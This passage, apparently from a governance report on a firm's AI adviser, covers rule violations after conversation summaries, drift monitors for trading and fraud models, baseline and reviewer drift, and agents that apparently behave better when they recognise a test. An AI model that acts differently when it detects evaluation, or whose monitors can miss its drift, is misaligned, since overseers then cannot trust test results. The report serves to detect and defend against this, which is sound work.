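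The models broke a rule in 38% of the tests where the summary had dropped it, and in none where the summary had kept it. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 the whole conversation without a summary, and it didn't break the rule. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back. So that model broke the rule because it was missing from the summary, not because the conversation was long.

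An organisation's own principles are most at risk. After a summary, violations of rules about spending limits, regions or the language of emails rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models tend to refuse those requests anyway. Training doesn't teach models an organisation's own rules, such as the invented company's rule of telling customers about a €10 payment.

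Adding the rule again after every summary brought violations back to zero and took only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. The software kept the standing instructions whole, so rules placed there were also safe, but rules that a user had typed into the conversation were not. The company should therefore put its principles in the standing instructions and check that its software sends them in full with every request. Chen made the summaries very short and ended every test with a forbidden request, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work.

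Automatic alarms are not yet much help in detecting drift within a single conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested rules developed on one model, unchanged, on two others. Within 33 turns, a cumulative-sum rule detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler rule detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted. For now, a company will probably do better to keep conversations short and to test how its adviser behaves at the end of a long one.

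### A policy that changes inside every limit

An agent can widen its searches without any visible breach, as the simulated asset manager's did, and its whole way of deciding can change without breaking a single limit. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulate a trading system that chooses the size of each trade:

size = other inputs − θ × cost

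θ sets how strongly the system reacts to trading costs, and a limit keeps every trade between −1.5 and 1.5. For the first 300 periods θ is 0.2, as the firm approved. Then it jumps to 1.2, so the system reacts six times as strongly. Every trade still falls within the limit, and profits may even look better. A risk manager who checked only limits and profits would have no reason to step in.

The change shows in how costs and trades move together. In this model their covariance is −θ times the variance of cost, as long as the limit doesn't interfere, so a larger θ makes it more strongly negative. A monitor that used only the observed costs and trades raised the alarm 55 periods after the change. A second monitor, which reran the system's decisions with different costs and everything else held constant, raised it after only 7 periods because the other influences on each trade cancelled out.

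Their second simulation is closer to the work of an AI adviser. A fraud model starts to count membership of a certain customer group against people, while its operator keeps the overall share of declined payments at 12.5%. The share of legitimate payments wrongly declined rises from 11% to 25% in that group and falls to 5% among everyone else. Neither the overall decline rate nor the fraud losses raised an alarm in the next 200 batches of payments. A measure of how far the wrong decisions lay from the borderline raised an alarm after 13 batches. Both examples are synthetic, and the fraud monitor missed about one change in six when the researchers weakened the change.

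The invented company can rerun decisions without using the mathematics. Suppose its adviser always recommends the top 30% of applicants. When the company approved the adviser, an extra hour's commute lowered an applicant's score by one point, but by autumn it lowers the score by six. The adviser still recommends 30% of applicants and no rule mentions commuting, but fewer people from poorer districts now get interviews. To detect this change, the company could take 100 recent applications each quarter, change only the home address, rescore them, and compare the effect on the score with the effect at approval.

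### When the comparison itself misleads

All these methods measure change from a baseline, and the baseline may have been wrong from the start. Aldridge and Krawciw warn that if a model was already unfair when the firm approved it, a monitor calibrated on that model will detect changes from its normal behaviour but never the unfairness. The cumulative sum above has the same weakness, because it treats four departures from principle a week as normal. The company therefore also needs fixed limits, such as its 3% ceiling on such departures, and agreed answers that people worked out from the law and the principles without looking at the adviser's output.

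Drift can also build up over several updates if the company compares each version only with the previous one. If the departure rate starts at 2% and each of six updates adds 0.3 percentage points, no single update would look significantly worse than the one before, but the rate would reach 3.8%. The company should compare every new version with both the previous version and the one it originally approved, and reset the baseline only where it has deliberately revised a principle.

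The people who judge the outputs may drift along with the adviser. A reviewer who has read curt letters for a year may no longer find them curt, so the failure count stays flat while the letters get worse. Mixing old letters into her work will show whether her verdicts have changed, but the manager who writes the criteria may have shifted in the same direction. It would help to keep fifty letters that staff wrote before the firm began using the adviser, and have people from outside the department compare each one with a recent letter on a similar complaint, without knowing which is which. If they preferred the older letter in 35 of the 50 pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p is about 0.007). Nobody can say how quickly standards slip in an ordinary office. The Greek teachers stayed too close to a wrong score after seeing it once, but each marked only one exercise.

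Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Menon and colleagues saw explicit signs of this in some of their transcripts and suggest that it may have affected how the agents followed instructions. An adviser that took more care during tests could pass every reference case while its everyday letters got worse. The company can make its cases harder to recognise by building them from real requests, keeping the usual spelling mistakes and attachments, and giving applicants realistic names.

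A firm can also check directly whether its AI adviser behaves differently in tests than in live use. Suppose reviewers failed 12 of 200 live replies last month, but only 3 fail when the firm reruns the same requests in its testing tool. The model may have recognised the test, but it may also have changed since then, or the tool may be sending different documents. The firm could send the same requests through the live system on the same day as the test, unmarked as tests, and stop the replies before they reach customers. If about 12 fail there and 3 fail in the testing tool, something about the test is making the adviser look better than it is. The firm should rely on the live samples until it finds the cause.
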